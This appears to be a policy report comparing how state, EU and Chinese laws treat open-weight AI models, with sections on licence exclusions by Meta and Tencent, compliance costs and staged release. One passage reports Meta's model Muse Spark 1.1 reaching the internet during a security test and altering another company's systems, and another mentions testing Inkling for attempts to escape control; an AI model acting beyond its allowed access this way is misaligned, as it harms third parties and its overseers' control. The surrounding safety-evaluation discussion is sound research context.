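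| China | Probably none for publishing weights; filing, security assessment, content controls and labels if it runs a public service there | The same |

The large developer cannot avoid the laws of any of the three states because, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

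The tutoring firm may not be a frontier developer, even though its model is above the state threshold. The laws add fine-tuning to the original training run, which brings the model's total to 2.02 × 10²⁶ operations. But California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold, and the firm has used a fiftieth of that amount. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. California could argue that the original run counts towards the firm's total, but the more natural reading excludes the firm. That reading removes much of the worry about startups that adapt very large models.

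The firm's position in Illinois is less clear. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed leaves out the words about what the person has used and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold. The firm might therefore have to provide a page of basic facts, such as the languages the tutor supports and its intended uses. It would not face the main civil penalties for omitting them, because those apply only to large developers.

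In the EU, the firm is far below the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider, which is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in this case. Even if the large developer kept its compute figure secret, the firm would still be below the Commission's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

China's measures for AI services offered to the public do not cover research, development or internal use, according to Pillsbury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* noted that an earlier draft left unclear whether a downloadable open-source model counted as a service.

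If the firm offered its tutor to Chinese teenagers, inspectors could require it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). The firm could describe the lessons it added, but not the data used to train the original model unless the large developer had published those details.

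The large developer could also face obligations in China without running a chatbot there, because companies that supply technology for other people's services must also register and undergo a security assessment. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the example of Baidu, which filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and website and again as technical support for business customers. A foreign developer that only publishes a model file fits that category poorly, but one that sells Chinese companies help with its model might fit it well.

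### One set of documents

The large developer could write one safety framework and one transparency report for all three states. Each state requires a framework on the same ten topics and a report with the same basic facts, and each accepts a model card that contains those facts. The differences are minor. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and Illinois requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. A company that does both also satisfies California's rules.

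Filings cause more duplication. Each state requires regular summaries of risk from internal use, sent to its own agency. New York and Illinois also require an ownership statement, which for a private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The company can reuse most of the text, but it must track different addresses, renewal dates and fees. Both states divide the cost of running their programmes among the large developers, so each company's share could be substantial if only a few qualify.

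Deadlines for reporting incidents vary more. Suppose someone uses a copy of the model to shut down a city's power grid, and people die. The state deadlines range from 72 hours to 15 days. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death, according to CSIS. If people are still in imminent danger, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The company can meet every deadline by sending the same report everywhere on the first day. An early report is more likely to contain mistakes, but all three states let the company amend it later.

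Each state law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. A federal guidance document can qualify, so Congress would not have to pass a law. Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits. These provisions don't cover reports written for another state or for the EU, which are the reports a company is most likely to have ready.

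The documents the EU requires overlap with those the states require but go further. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, model cards and incident reports among the duties common to California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act. A company that assesses the wider range of risks covered by the EU rules will have done most of the analysis the states require. It could also use much the same summary of its training data for the EU and for California, which has a separate law on training data.

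Even so, a cautious lawyer might keep the European and American documents separate. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a promise made to satisfy the European Commission could become enforceable in California. The company could reduce that risk by writing a shared text for both and putting the extra European commitments in an annex of their own.

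None of the duties in the table conflict. The large developer can obey all five governments with one set of weights, as long as whoever runs a public service in China handles the content rules there. If the developer ran that service itself, a conflict could arise, because Chinese inspectors could ask it to explain unpublished details of its algorithms and the American government could forbid it to export them. The developer could avoid this conflict without withdrawing its weights, by not offering a service in China.

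California's rule on revoking licences for image generators comes closer to conflicting with European law, but mainly for small non-profits that need Europe's exemptions for free software. The large developer's model is too powerful to qualify for the AI Act's exemption anyway.

### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS found a similar pattern when it compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, covering developments up to June 2026. Six were state bills, of which three had become law (in California, New York and Illinois), one had been vetoed (SB 1047), and two were pending (in Michigan and Massachusetts). The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic.

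All nine ask developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. An open developer can do all of this before release, so this area of agreement suits open models fairly well. The frameworks differ on four questions of scope:

- **Who is covered.** Most place duties only on developers. SB 1047 would also have covered cloud companies and auditors, and the Illinois and Michigan bills include duties for outside evaluators.
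- **Size.** The EU's threshold for safety duties is a tenth of the one in the enacted state laws. Michigan's bill would use spending instead, at least $5 million on the model and $100 million on computing over a year.
- **Types of risk.** All the state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.
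- **Level of harm.** The enacted state laws are mainly about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, whereas a single death can be a serious incident under the EU's rules.

The difference in compute thresholds has the clearest practical effect. In May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered about six times as many models as the states' threshold of 10²⁶. The states' threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the state duties will still apply only to companies with high revenue.

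The agreement among the nine frameworks is weaker evidence against a patchwork than it looks. Only three are binding state laws, and the EU's Code is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law. CSIS chose frameworks with the same purpose and left out China's and South Korea's rules. CSIS also says that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups influenced several of the frameworks, which helps explain why they are similar.

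The agreement may not last either. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum that companies and other interested parties could accept. Independent testing was still in dispute, and legislators had removed it from the California and New York bills before they became law. CSIS noted that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained SB 1047's shutdown duty, but Governor Newsom's administration has since proposed a new shutdown duty in its recommendations of 18 November 2026. New York's regulator can also write further rules, so states whose statutes now match closely could still end up with different requirements.

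### Laws for products

Chatbot laws are a bigger risk to the tutoring firm than the frontier laws. The frontier laws apply mainly to powerful models from rich companies, while many chatbot laws depend on what the product does and who uses it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, describes several that could affect a friendly tutor for teenagers. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon lets individuals sue. Maine bans therapy chatbots, which might affect the firm if its tutor started counselling anxious pupils.

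The firm can meet most of these rules with one cautious product. It can tell every user that the tutor is a machine, have the tutor respond well to signs of self-harm, and stop it from offering therapy. The rules therefore vary but mostly don't conflict, though the firm still has to work out whether each state counts a friendly tutor as a companion.

A Tennessee law could threaten open release more than all three frontier laws together if courts read it as broadly as Engine does. Engine reports that the law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. People can also sue for $150,000 in damages, and courts can order a company to shut down or retrain the model. The firm could refuse customers from Tennessee, but it could not keep its published weights out of the state or retrain other people's copies. The large developer would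 have the same difficulty, because almost any general-purpose language model can hold a conversation.

Rules on hiring and synthetic media also apply to particular uses. If the firm had built a tool to screen job applicants, it would have to provide the notices and disclosures that Colorado's new law requires from January 2027. In California, AB 621 makes a company liable if it keeps supporting a deepfake pornography service after someone has notified it. A company that runs an image model for such a service can cut the service off, but a developer that has only published the weights may have no continuing support to withdraw. Engine expects future bills to extend liability to others, including makers of AI tools and hosts.

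Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a newsletter article that opposes most of these state bills, describes three ways state law could develop. States may converge on one standard. They may settle on a few, with the strictest becoming the national norm, as happened with data privacy. Or they may produce rules too varied to group. The frontier laws have so far followed the first path, while the chatbot laws look more like the third. Davis Wright Tremaine's description therefore fits the large developer's safety duties, while the tutoring firm faces something closer to a patchwork.

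### What bill counts leave out

People who warn of a patchwork often cite the number of bills. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 45 states in the 2026 session. Most had no effect on developers because they did not become law. Of almost 100 chatbot bills, at least a dozen passed.

Many bills also have little to do with building models. Hyperdimensional says the vast majority of the 1,000 or more introduced in 2025 were harmless, such as those setting up study committees. In January 2026, however, its author thought numerous bills now contained substantial new rules. One New York bill would have required every generative AI developer, including open-weight developers, to publish the web address of every source of training data. A Florida bill would have made companion chatbots remind users every hour that the chatbots were not human, with no exemption for open models. These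 examples show that legislators sometimes overlook open developers, but a critic chose them and described the bills as introduced.

Even a count of enacted laws can include some that no developer ever had to obey. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but a court paused its enforcement and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The number of frontier laws is also uncertain. Engine calls Illinois the third state with a frontier safety law, but says that Connecticut's new law also regulates frontier developers.

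A more useful count would include only the laws that apply to a particular developer and require something it doesn't already do. For the large developer, Illinois's audit would count as a major addition, but most of the safety framework would not. For the tutoring firm, one broad chatbot law could matter more than hundreds of failed bills.

### What compliance costs

Latham & Watkins compared the three frontier laws and concluded that companies already complying in California and New York would need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028. The law firm sells compliance advice, so it has little reason to understate the work. Engine also relied on a review of state laws, but warned that a startup with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. Both may be right, because they are describing different companies. Neither gives a cost in dollars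 or separates open developers from closed ones.

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's budget, as some invented figures illustrate. If the three frontier laws together cost the large developer $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its revenue. Some of that spending would not be due to the laws, since the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, according to California's legislature. If a lawyer charges the five-person tutoring firm $5,000 to check its product against each of a dozen chatbot laws, the $60,000 total could be a large part of the firm's budget, before it has changed anything in the product.

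Audits could cost more than the other paperwork. Latham & Watkins expects few people to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that Illinois requires, and a shortage of auditors would probably raise their fees.

Keeping track of the rules is also a burden. CSIS specialists compared these laws in detail and still gave Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days, when the law sets it at 72 hours. A large developer that made the same mistake could be fined. A small firm is less likely to have a specialist to catch the error.

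Researchers would have to compare the same model released openly and as a closed service to find out how much the rules cost open developers in particular. An open developer would probably spend more on testing before release, because it has to consider what people could do after removing the safeguards. It may spend less afterwards, because it has no customer accounts to monitor. An average for all AI companies would hide these differences and be of little use to legislators deciding whether open developers need different treatment.

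## Have laws changed what developers release, and where?

Licences are better evidence of whether developers change what they publish than estimates of compliance costs are. A developer that doesn't want people in a certain country to use its model has to say so in writing. In 2024 and 2025, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent both published weights on terms that excluded Europeans. By late 2026, both were publishing new models without those terms, even though more of the EU's AI rules had taken effect.

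### Meta's exclusion of European developers

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, but that it would not release the model in the EU. RightsTech's *Meta won't release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes Meta spokesperson Kate McLaughlin, who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

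Meta wrote the exclusion into its acceptable use policies. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights in multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but exempts people who only use a product that contains the model. Anyone who read only the licence for the earlier Llama 3.2 could have missed the restriction, because that licence grants "worldwide" rights and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for Europeans.

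Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the exclusion depends on where a company is based, not on where people use the model. An American company's engineers in Paris may build a product on Llama 4, and the company may sell it to French customers, but a French startup may not build the same product.

The exclusion restricted Europeans more over time. They could still use the text-only models in the Llama 3 family, but both Llama 4 models that Meta published, Scout and Maverick, were multimodal. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reports that European companies and individuals had no right to install them or offer customised training.

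### Tencent's wider exclusion

Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the United Kingdom and South Korea as well as the EU. The exclusion appears in the licences for a video generator (December 2024), two 3D object generators (January and June 2025) and an image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0 (September 2025; Tencent, 2025).

In the January licence, for Hunyuan3D 2.0, Tencent (2025) forbids people to use, modify, distribute or display the model, or anything it produces, in the excluded places. A designer in Toronto could use the model to make a character for a video game, but would breach the licence by selling the game in Berlin. In another clause, Tencent disclaims any rights in what users generate, so it would have to rely on its contract with the designer to stop the sale. The licence gives no reason for excluding these places.

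| | Meta's multimodal Llama models | Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what the terms exclude | People domiciled in the EU and companies based there | Any use in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Products built elsewhere and sold in the excluded places | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Reason given | "Unpredictable" regulation | None in the licence |
| Terms of newer models | Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 for Hy3 and Hy4 |

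### Newer models without the exclusion

In April 2026 Tencent published a preview of its Hy3 language model under its own community licence, according to Tencent's *Hy3 preview* page. It released the full version on 6 July under Apache 2.0, which excludes no country. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* calls the change a significant reversal. On 20 November Tencent also released the weights of its flagship Hy4 under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

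Meta's change was just as clear. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a multimodal model that Meta published on 10 August under Apache 2.0. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

Neither company lifted the restrictions on all its older models. Meta's FAQ page, which links to the new Muse models, still explains the EU restrictions on Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Tencent revised the Hunyuan3D licence after closing the subsidiary that had granted it, but kept the exclusion. Hy4 can interpret images and video, but its release is weak evidence of what Tencent would do with a new image or 3D generator.

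### Do exclusions work?

A regional exclusion in a licence mainly stops people who follow licence terms. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it can't see what people put into a downloaded Llama model or get out of it, so it has no direct way to tell where a copy is running.

Some individuals do take the licence terms seriously. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image and video tools, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could lawfully make videos with Tencent's model and put them on YouTube. Arunderan had also heard a rumour that another creator had taken down a video because of the licence.

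Exclusions probably affect what European companies build more than what individuals run at home, because a company's customers and investors may ask it to prove that it has the right to use its software.

A European who ignores the exclusion takes on most of the legal risk. Tencent could sue for copyright infringement, although courts have yet to settle whether copyright covers weights. A contract claim would be harder, because the Hunyuan3D agreement opens with a statement that it does not apply in the EU, yet under its terms anyone who uses the model has accepted it. If the agreement did bind an EU user, that user would have to protect Tencent against third-party claims arising from their use, and any dispute would go to a court in Hong Kong. If the agreement did not bind the user, Tencent could not rely on its disclaimers against them.

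A European company that ignores the exclusion can also become responsible for the model under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. A startup in Milan that built an advertising tool on HunyuanImage 3.0 might therefore have to summarise training data it had never seen. Meta's clause is less likely to have this effect, because Meta lets companies from outside the EU sell products containing its models there.

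### What hosts have done

A host can make an exclusion more effective by blocking downloads. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records a notice on the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal models when Meta released Llama 3.2: "Meta-llama has disallowed access to this model in the EU." The notice attributes the decision to Meta, so Hugging Face was carrying out the developer's choice, and European law affected the host only indirectly.

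A barrier like this covers only the pages where the developer asks for it. Someone outside the EU can download the files and upload them elsewhere, and the new host may not check where its visitors are. Tencent requires anyone who passes on its models to include the licence, so the exclusion should appear with each copy. For example, a code server run by another company holds a copy of Tencent's (2025) licence for Hunyuan3D 2.1 with the exclusion in its first lines, but a licence file does not stop anyone from downloading a model.

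Hosts also miss some breaches of a developer's terms, such as the altered copies of Amazon's Ergo on Hugging Face. California will make hosts responsible for some image generators from 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they will remove more files as a result.

### Which laws were behind the exclusions?

Privacy law is the most likely legal reason Meta excluded Europe. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, citing Axios, reports that Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under the EU's privacy laws. Regulators had said Meta might be breaking those laws by training models on data from its social networks. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta had already paused plans to train on European and British users' data after pressure from privacy groups.

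The AI Act explains Meta's decision less well. It was not yet in force when Meta made its announcement, and its duties for general-purpose models also apply to text-only models, which Meta kept available in Europe. Meta may still have worried about how officials would apply the Act later.

Privacy law doesn't fully explain the EU exclusion either. Meta had paused its training plans in the UK as well, but its licence terms excluded only the EU. Meta may also have wanted to put pressure on European regulators, since withholding a popular product gives its users a reason to complain to their governments. Meta had warned that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". ITPro notes that Apple had said a month earlier it would withhold some iPhone features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

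Tencent's reasons are harder to identify. The three places it excluded shared no AI law. The UK has no general AI statute, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect more than a year after the licence for Tencent's video generator. All three have strict privacy laws, so privacy is a plausible reason, but nothing in the licence confirms it. A user in a discussion on Tencent's *Hy3* page said that Tencent also excluded Europeans from a translation model, which would mean that rules on labelling generated images can't be the whole explanation.

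Fear of copying and concern for safety don't explain why a company would exclude particular countries. Tencent's ban on using Hunyuan3D's output to improve other AI models suggests a fear of copying, but it applies to users everywhere. A model too dangerous to release in Germany would also be too dangerous to release in Canada, since anyone could copy the files from one country to the other.

### Why the companies changed their terms

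Tencent dropped its exclusion less than a month before the Commission gained its AI Act enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Meta released Muse Glimmer eight days after that date. This timing suggests that the Act was not the main reason for the exclusions, since the companies would then have been likely to keep them as it took effect.

Both companies had commercial reasons to change. VentureBeat reports that the geographical limits had hindered adoption of Tencent's models. When Tencent (2026) announced wider access to Hy3, it described a cloud business operating in Europe and a South Korean partner, Cafe24, that would offer the model to its customers. It would have been awkward to promote Hy3 in those markets while forbidding developers there to download it. User feedback may also have played a part, since a European user on the Hy3 page thanked Tencent for listening to it.

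Tencent reports that Hy3 received more than 68 times as many API calls as its previous model. This is poor evidence of the new licence's effect, because Hy3 was also a better model and developers who call a hosted model don't need to download the weights.

Meta's decisions to stop publishing its best models and later resume also seem to have been mainly commercial. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta kept its models closed to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, then returned to open weights as the cost of running AI rose and businesses wanted more control. Fortune emphasises competition with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

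The AI Act may have encouraged more permissive terms. Its exemption for open-source models favours licences like Apache 2.0, while Meta's Llama licences and Tencent's Hunyuan3D licence would not qualify. Neither company has cited the exemption as its reason, but this explanation would fit the timing better than the idea that the Act drives developers out of Europe.

### Open releases under the new laws

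Developers have continued to publish strong models since the new laws took effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. Between August and early December 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent published Hy4. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

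Mistral's release is particularly informative because Mistral is based in Paris and can't escape European law by excluding Europeans from its licence. Amazon responded to European law by disclaiming high-risk uses of Ergo.

These releases show that the new laws have not ended open release, but they are weaker evidence that the laws have had no effect. Most open models fall below SB 53's threshold. A model such as Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is almost certainly above the EU's much lower threshold for general-purpose models. But developers may have released such models because compliance was easy, they expected little enforcement, or they ignored the rules. Some companies still had no public summary of their training data in August.

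Cancelled releases are also harder to observe than actual ones. Meta was unusual in publicly naming a model, a region and a legal reason. A small team that quietly abandons a model because it can't afford a lawyer leaves no licence to examine. A simple count of delays caused by regulation might also wrongly include Z.ai's two-week security review of GLM-5.3.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that Meta withheld some models from European developers because of how it viewed European regulation. It doesn't establish that the AI Act or SB 53 has reduced the number or quality of open models. To find out, researchers could compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, before and after the law took effect. Too few open developers have crossed the American threshold for that comparison yet. A more direct test will come when a large American company trains a model with more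 than 10²⁶ operations and has to decide whether to publish its weights.

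## Would a common release rule reduce the patchwork or add to it?

Meta and Tencent each kept some models out of Europe through their licences and later dropped the restriction from new releases. If many governments started deciding which models developers may publish, such exclusions could return on a larger scale. The argument that broad release rules would fragment governance has four premises:

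1. Governments will set different thresholds for what developers may publish.
2. A published model reaches all of their countries at once.
3. The developer therefore has to obey the strictest government or leave its market.
4. Releases will move to the country with the laxest rules.

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of the American agency's 2024 advice on open weights, warns that American choices about weights could prompt other countries to restrict open-source systems, and so divide the internet by how open each country's AI is. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, claims that the mix of European, American and Chinese rules produces "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies pick whichever country's rules suit them. Lovén gives no example of a developer that has done so.

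### How well the premises hold

Governments set different thresholds, but they also copy each other, as Illinois copied California and New York. Different thresholds do little harm if one set of tests can satisfy them all. The more serious problem is a model that one government forbids and another allows. That seemed close in July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported then that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. By early December, neither had banned them.

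A published model file can reach every country, but legislators decide whether the developer is responsible when it does. New York's law holds the developer responsible, while the EU can instead hold the company that brings the model into the European market responsible if the developer has clearly excluded that market.

Only developers that a government can punish have to consider whether to obey its rules or leave. A government can fine a company that has offices or customers in its territory, but it can do little to an anonymous group abroad that ignores the law. A law-abiding company can often satisfy the strictest government without much trouble, because it can test a model once and publish the same file everywhere. It has to choose between obeying and leaving only when a government bans the release or demands something no open developer can do.

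The claim that releases will move to the laxest country is the weakest of the four. A company can't escape California's frontier law by moving its office to Texas, because the law applies to any model offered to users in California. Mistral published Large 4 from Paris, under European rules. More likely, a developer already working under laxer rules will release models that others aren't allowed to.

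Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a similar case from June. The day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and marketed it as access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order gave Z.ai a selling point but did not cause the release, since Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight.

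Rules can also push developers from closed to open release without anyone relocating. The Biden administration's export rule could have done this, because it controlled closed weights but not published ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called this a possible "escape hatch" for countries that the rule placed in a middle tier, between America's closest allies and its adversaries. The rule did not last long enough to show how many countries would have used it.

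### Three countries and three developers

In a hypothetical case where countries' rules differ, three companies each train an open-weight model that is very good at finding software flaws. Country A bans the publication of such models anywhere its residents can download them. Country B requires an independent test that costs $2 million and takes 60 days, which all three models would pass. Country C has no rule.

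| Company | Where it does business | What it does | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | All three countries | Does not publish, because A could fine it | Nothing |
| Birch | B and C | Pays for the test, waits 60 days, and asks its host to block visitors from A | A tested model after 60 days |
| Cedar | C only | Publishes at once | An untested model on the first day |

Residents of all three countries can get Cedar's model on the first day, though people in A may need a copy from a friend or a tool that hides their location. A's ban has kept Alder's model off the internet, but A's residents can still get the capability.

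As a developer enters more countries, it takes on more rules and tends to end up bound by the strictest one set by any government that can punish it. The public, however, tends to get whatever access the laxest rule allows, because a single unregulated developer with a capable model can supply everyone.

Suppose A replaces its ban with B's test. Alder can publish, and both Alder and Birch need only one test. The patchwork has shrunk, but safety has barely changed because Cedar's untested model is still available. The public becomes safer only if C adopts the test too. If all three countries adopted A's ban instead, the patchwork would disappear, but there would be no lawful open models of this kind. A common rule can therefore be a bad rule, and it can reduce the burden on developers without making the public much safer.

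### How many countries could play the part of C?

The best objection to the fragmentation argument is that Cedar needs chips, and few countries have many of them. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centres in 39 countries. GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, were available in 30 of those countries. The United States and China had 49 of the cloud regions with GPUs, and all other countries together had 52. Training capacity is even more concentrated, with the United States holding about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters and China about 15%.

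For frontier models, then, country C would probably have to be the United States or China. If those two agreed on a test, it would cover nearly all frontier training, even if most other countries did nothing. MacCarthy makes a similar point about enforcement, arguing that the real gap is offshore companies and facilities that American law can't easily reach. MacCarthy's solution is cooperation with China, whose police already work with American ones against online scam centres.

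China can't be counted on to stay lax either. Webster described Beijing as undecided, and if it settles on tighter rules, developers there could lose their freedom to publish.

Governments can also regulate the companies that host models. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would have reduced ordinary business use of those models even if Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had ignored it.

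This objection is strong for training and mass use, but much weaker for one determined person with a finished model. That person needs only a few processors, which companies in 30 countries rent out. According to Gomes, programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on home computers, and American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware controls will therefore become less effective for any given model over time.

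Gomes proposes chips that can prove what they are running, overseen by an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. This might eventually make the laxest country's rules matter less, but older chips lack the feature, and many people would object to chips that report on their owners. Monitored cloud services with subsidised access would be easier to set up. They would give honest users less reason to go to places with no oversight, though they wouldn't attract criminals.

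### Five remedies and a trade

The table uses four points to compare five remedies for the patchwork and a proposed trade between AI companies and the government. Under mutual recognition, governments would accept one another's test results.

| Remedy | Safety gained | Burden on small developers | Chance of agreement | Resistance to relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption for open models | None; removes existing checks | Lowest | Poor for the strongest models | High, since there is no rule to escape |
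| Equal duties for open and closed models | High before release, low afterwards | High unless small or weak models are exempt | Fair | Low, unless access to a large market depends on compliance |
| Capability threshold with staged release | High for models ahead of those already public | Low, since most models fall below the threshold | Fair on the principle, poor on the details | Low if a rival can publish first |
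| Federal floor or ceiling | Depends on the federal standard | A ceiling could reduce it; a floor alone would not | Better for a floor in late 2026 | Low, since foreign developers can ignore both |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Little by itself | Falls, because one test serves several countries | Fair among allies, uncertain with China | Moderate if hosts ask for test results |
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | Uncertain | None, since only companies that want the protection take part | Poor in late 2026 | Moderate, because it gives users an alternative to foreign models |

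**A full exemption.** The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever American law does, and that biological attacks are limited more by laboratory skill, materials and screening than by access to written information. Like other arguments about marginal risk, this doesn't justify exempting a model far more capable than those already public. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner adds that if Washington restricts American open models, countries that want their own AI will build on Chinese ones. Rio built on a Chinese model when American law restricted no open models, so the shortage of strong American ones may matter more than any rule.

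MacCarthy's case for equal duties on open and closed models rests partly on an incident at Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to exempt that version from testing on the grounds that anyone will be able to download it.

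The main practical problem, raised in TBPN's *The Three Anthropic Proposals*, is that small companies with safe models could wait years in a review queue. A deadline would help, and a draft of the White House's voluntary framework gave the National Security Agency and CAISI up to 30 days per model, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*. Equal duties would not solve another problem TBPN raises, which is what a government would do if a foreign lab skipped the review and released a dangerous model by torrent (direct file sharing between users, with no central host to shut down).

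A federal floor or ceiling would settle only how American states and the federal government divide the work of regulation. A ceiling would help small firms most if it covered chatbot laws, which the frontier bills mostly leave to the states.

### Thinking Machines' staged path

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps and publishing the weights last, if at all. Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a developer might do this. The company, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

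At each step, the developer asks whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against its misuse are ready, then chooses the most open option the evidence supports.

| Stage | Who can do what | Purpose | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Selected defenders send requests | They find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the model | Monitoring, filters and the power to cut people off |
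| Monitored general access | The public sends requests | The developer learns how people try to misuse the model | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Users train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the developer's servers | Defenders build their own tools | The same, though users can do more harm than with requests alone |
| Open weights | Anyone downloads and alters the model | Users gain full control | None over downloaded copies |

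Vetted researchers would also be able to examine the model's internals before the public could. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. The developer may stop at any stage, and a model that is too risky to publish now may become safe enough once defences improve.

Before publishing Inkling, the company tested it for dangerous skills and other misuse, including with harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested the model for problems such as help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts to escape control. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and even these gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did.

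That comparison measures risk only against other open models, which is a common weakness. Thinking Machines calls such a result important but not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But neither Inkling model was at the frontier, so the company has not yet tried its approach on a model that would give everyone access to a dangerous new ability.

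A regulator couldn't enforce this path as it stands, because the company has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promises a more detailed framework. It also has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning, which it offers through its Tinker service.

The stages also have to fit into the time before someone else publishes an equally capable model. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts that lead at about six months. A developer could then spend two months on each of the first three stages, giving defenders a six-month head start, and publish the weights just as an open rival caught up.

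A developer gains much less by waiting to release a model that is only as good as existing open ones. A law should therefore require staged release only above a capability threshold, which would also spare most small developers the cost of running a hosted service first.

### Antitrust protection for open releases

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that developers choose Chinese models largely because American open releases are unpredictable. A company can't plan its products around a model that may never have a successor. The leading American labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

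Those labs also want something from Congress. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the labs want a safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Institute proposes a trade:

- a lab that claims the safe harbour may cooperate with its rivals on safety, theft and distillation at the frontier;
- in return, it commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule;
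- it publishes each one only after the model passes an independent risk evaluation.

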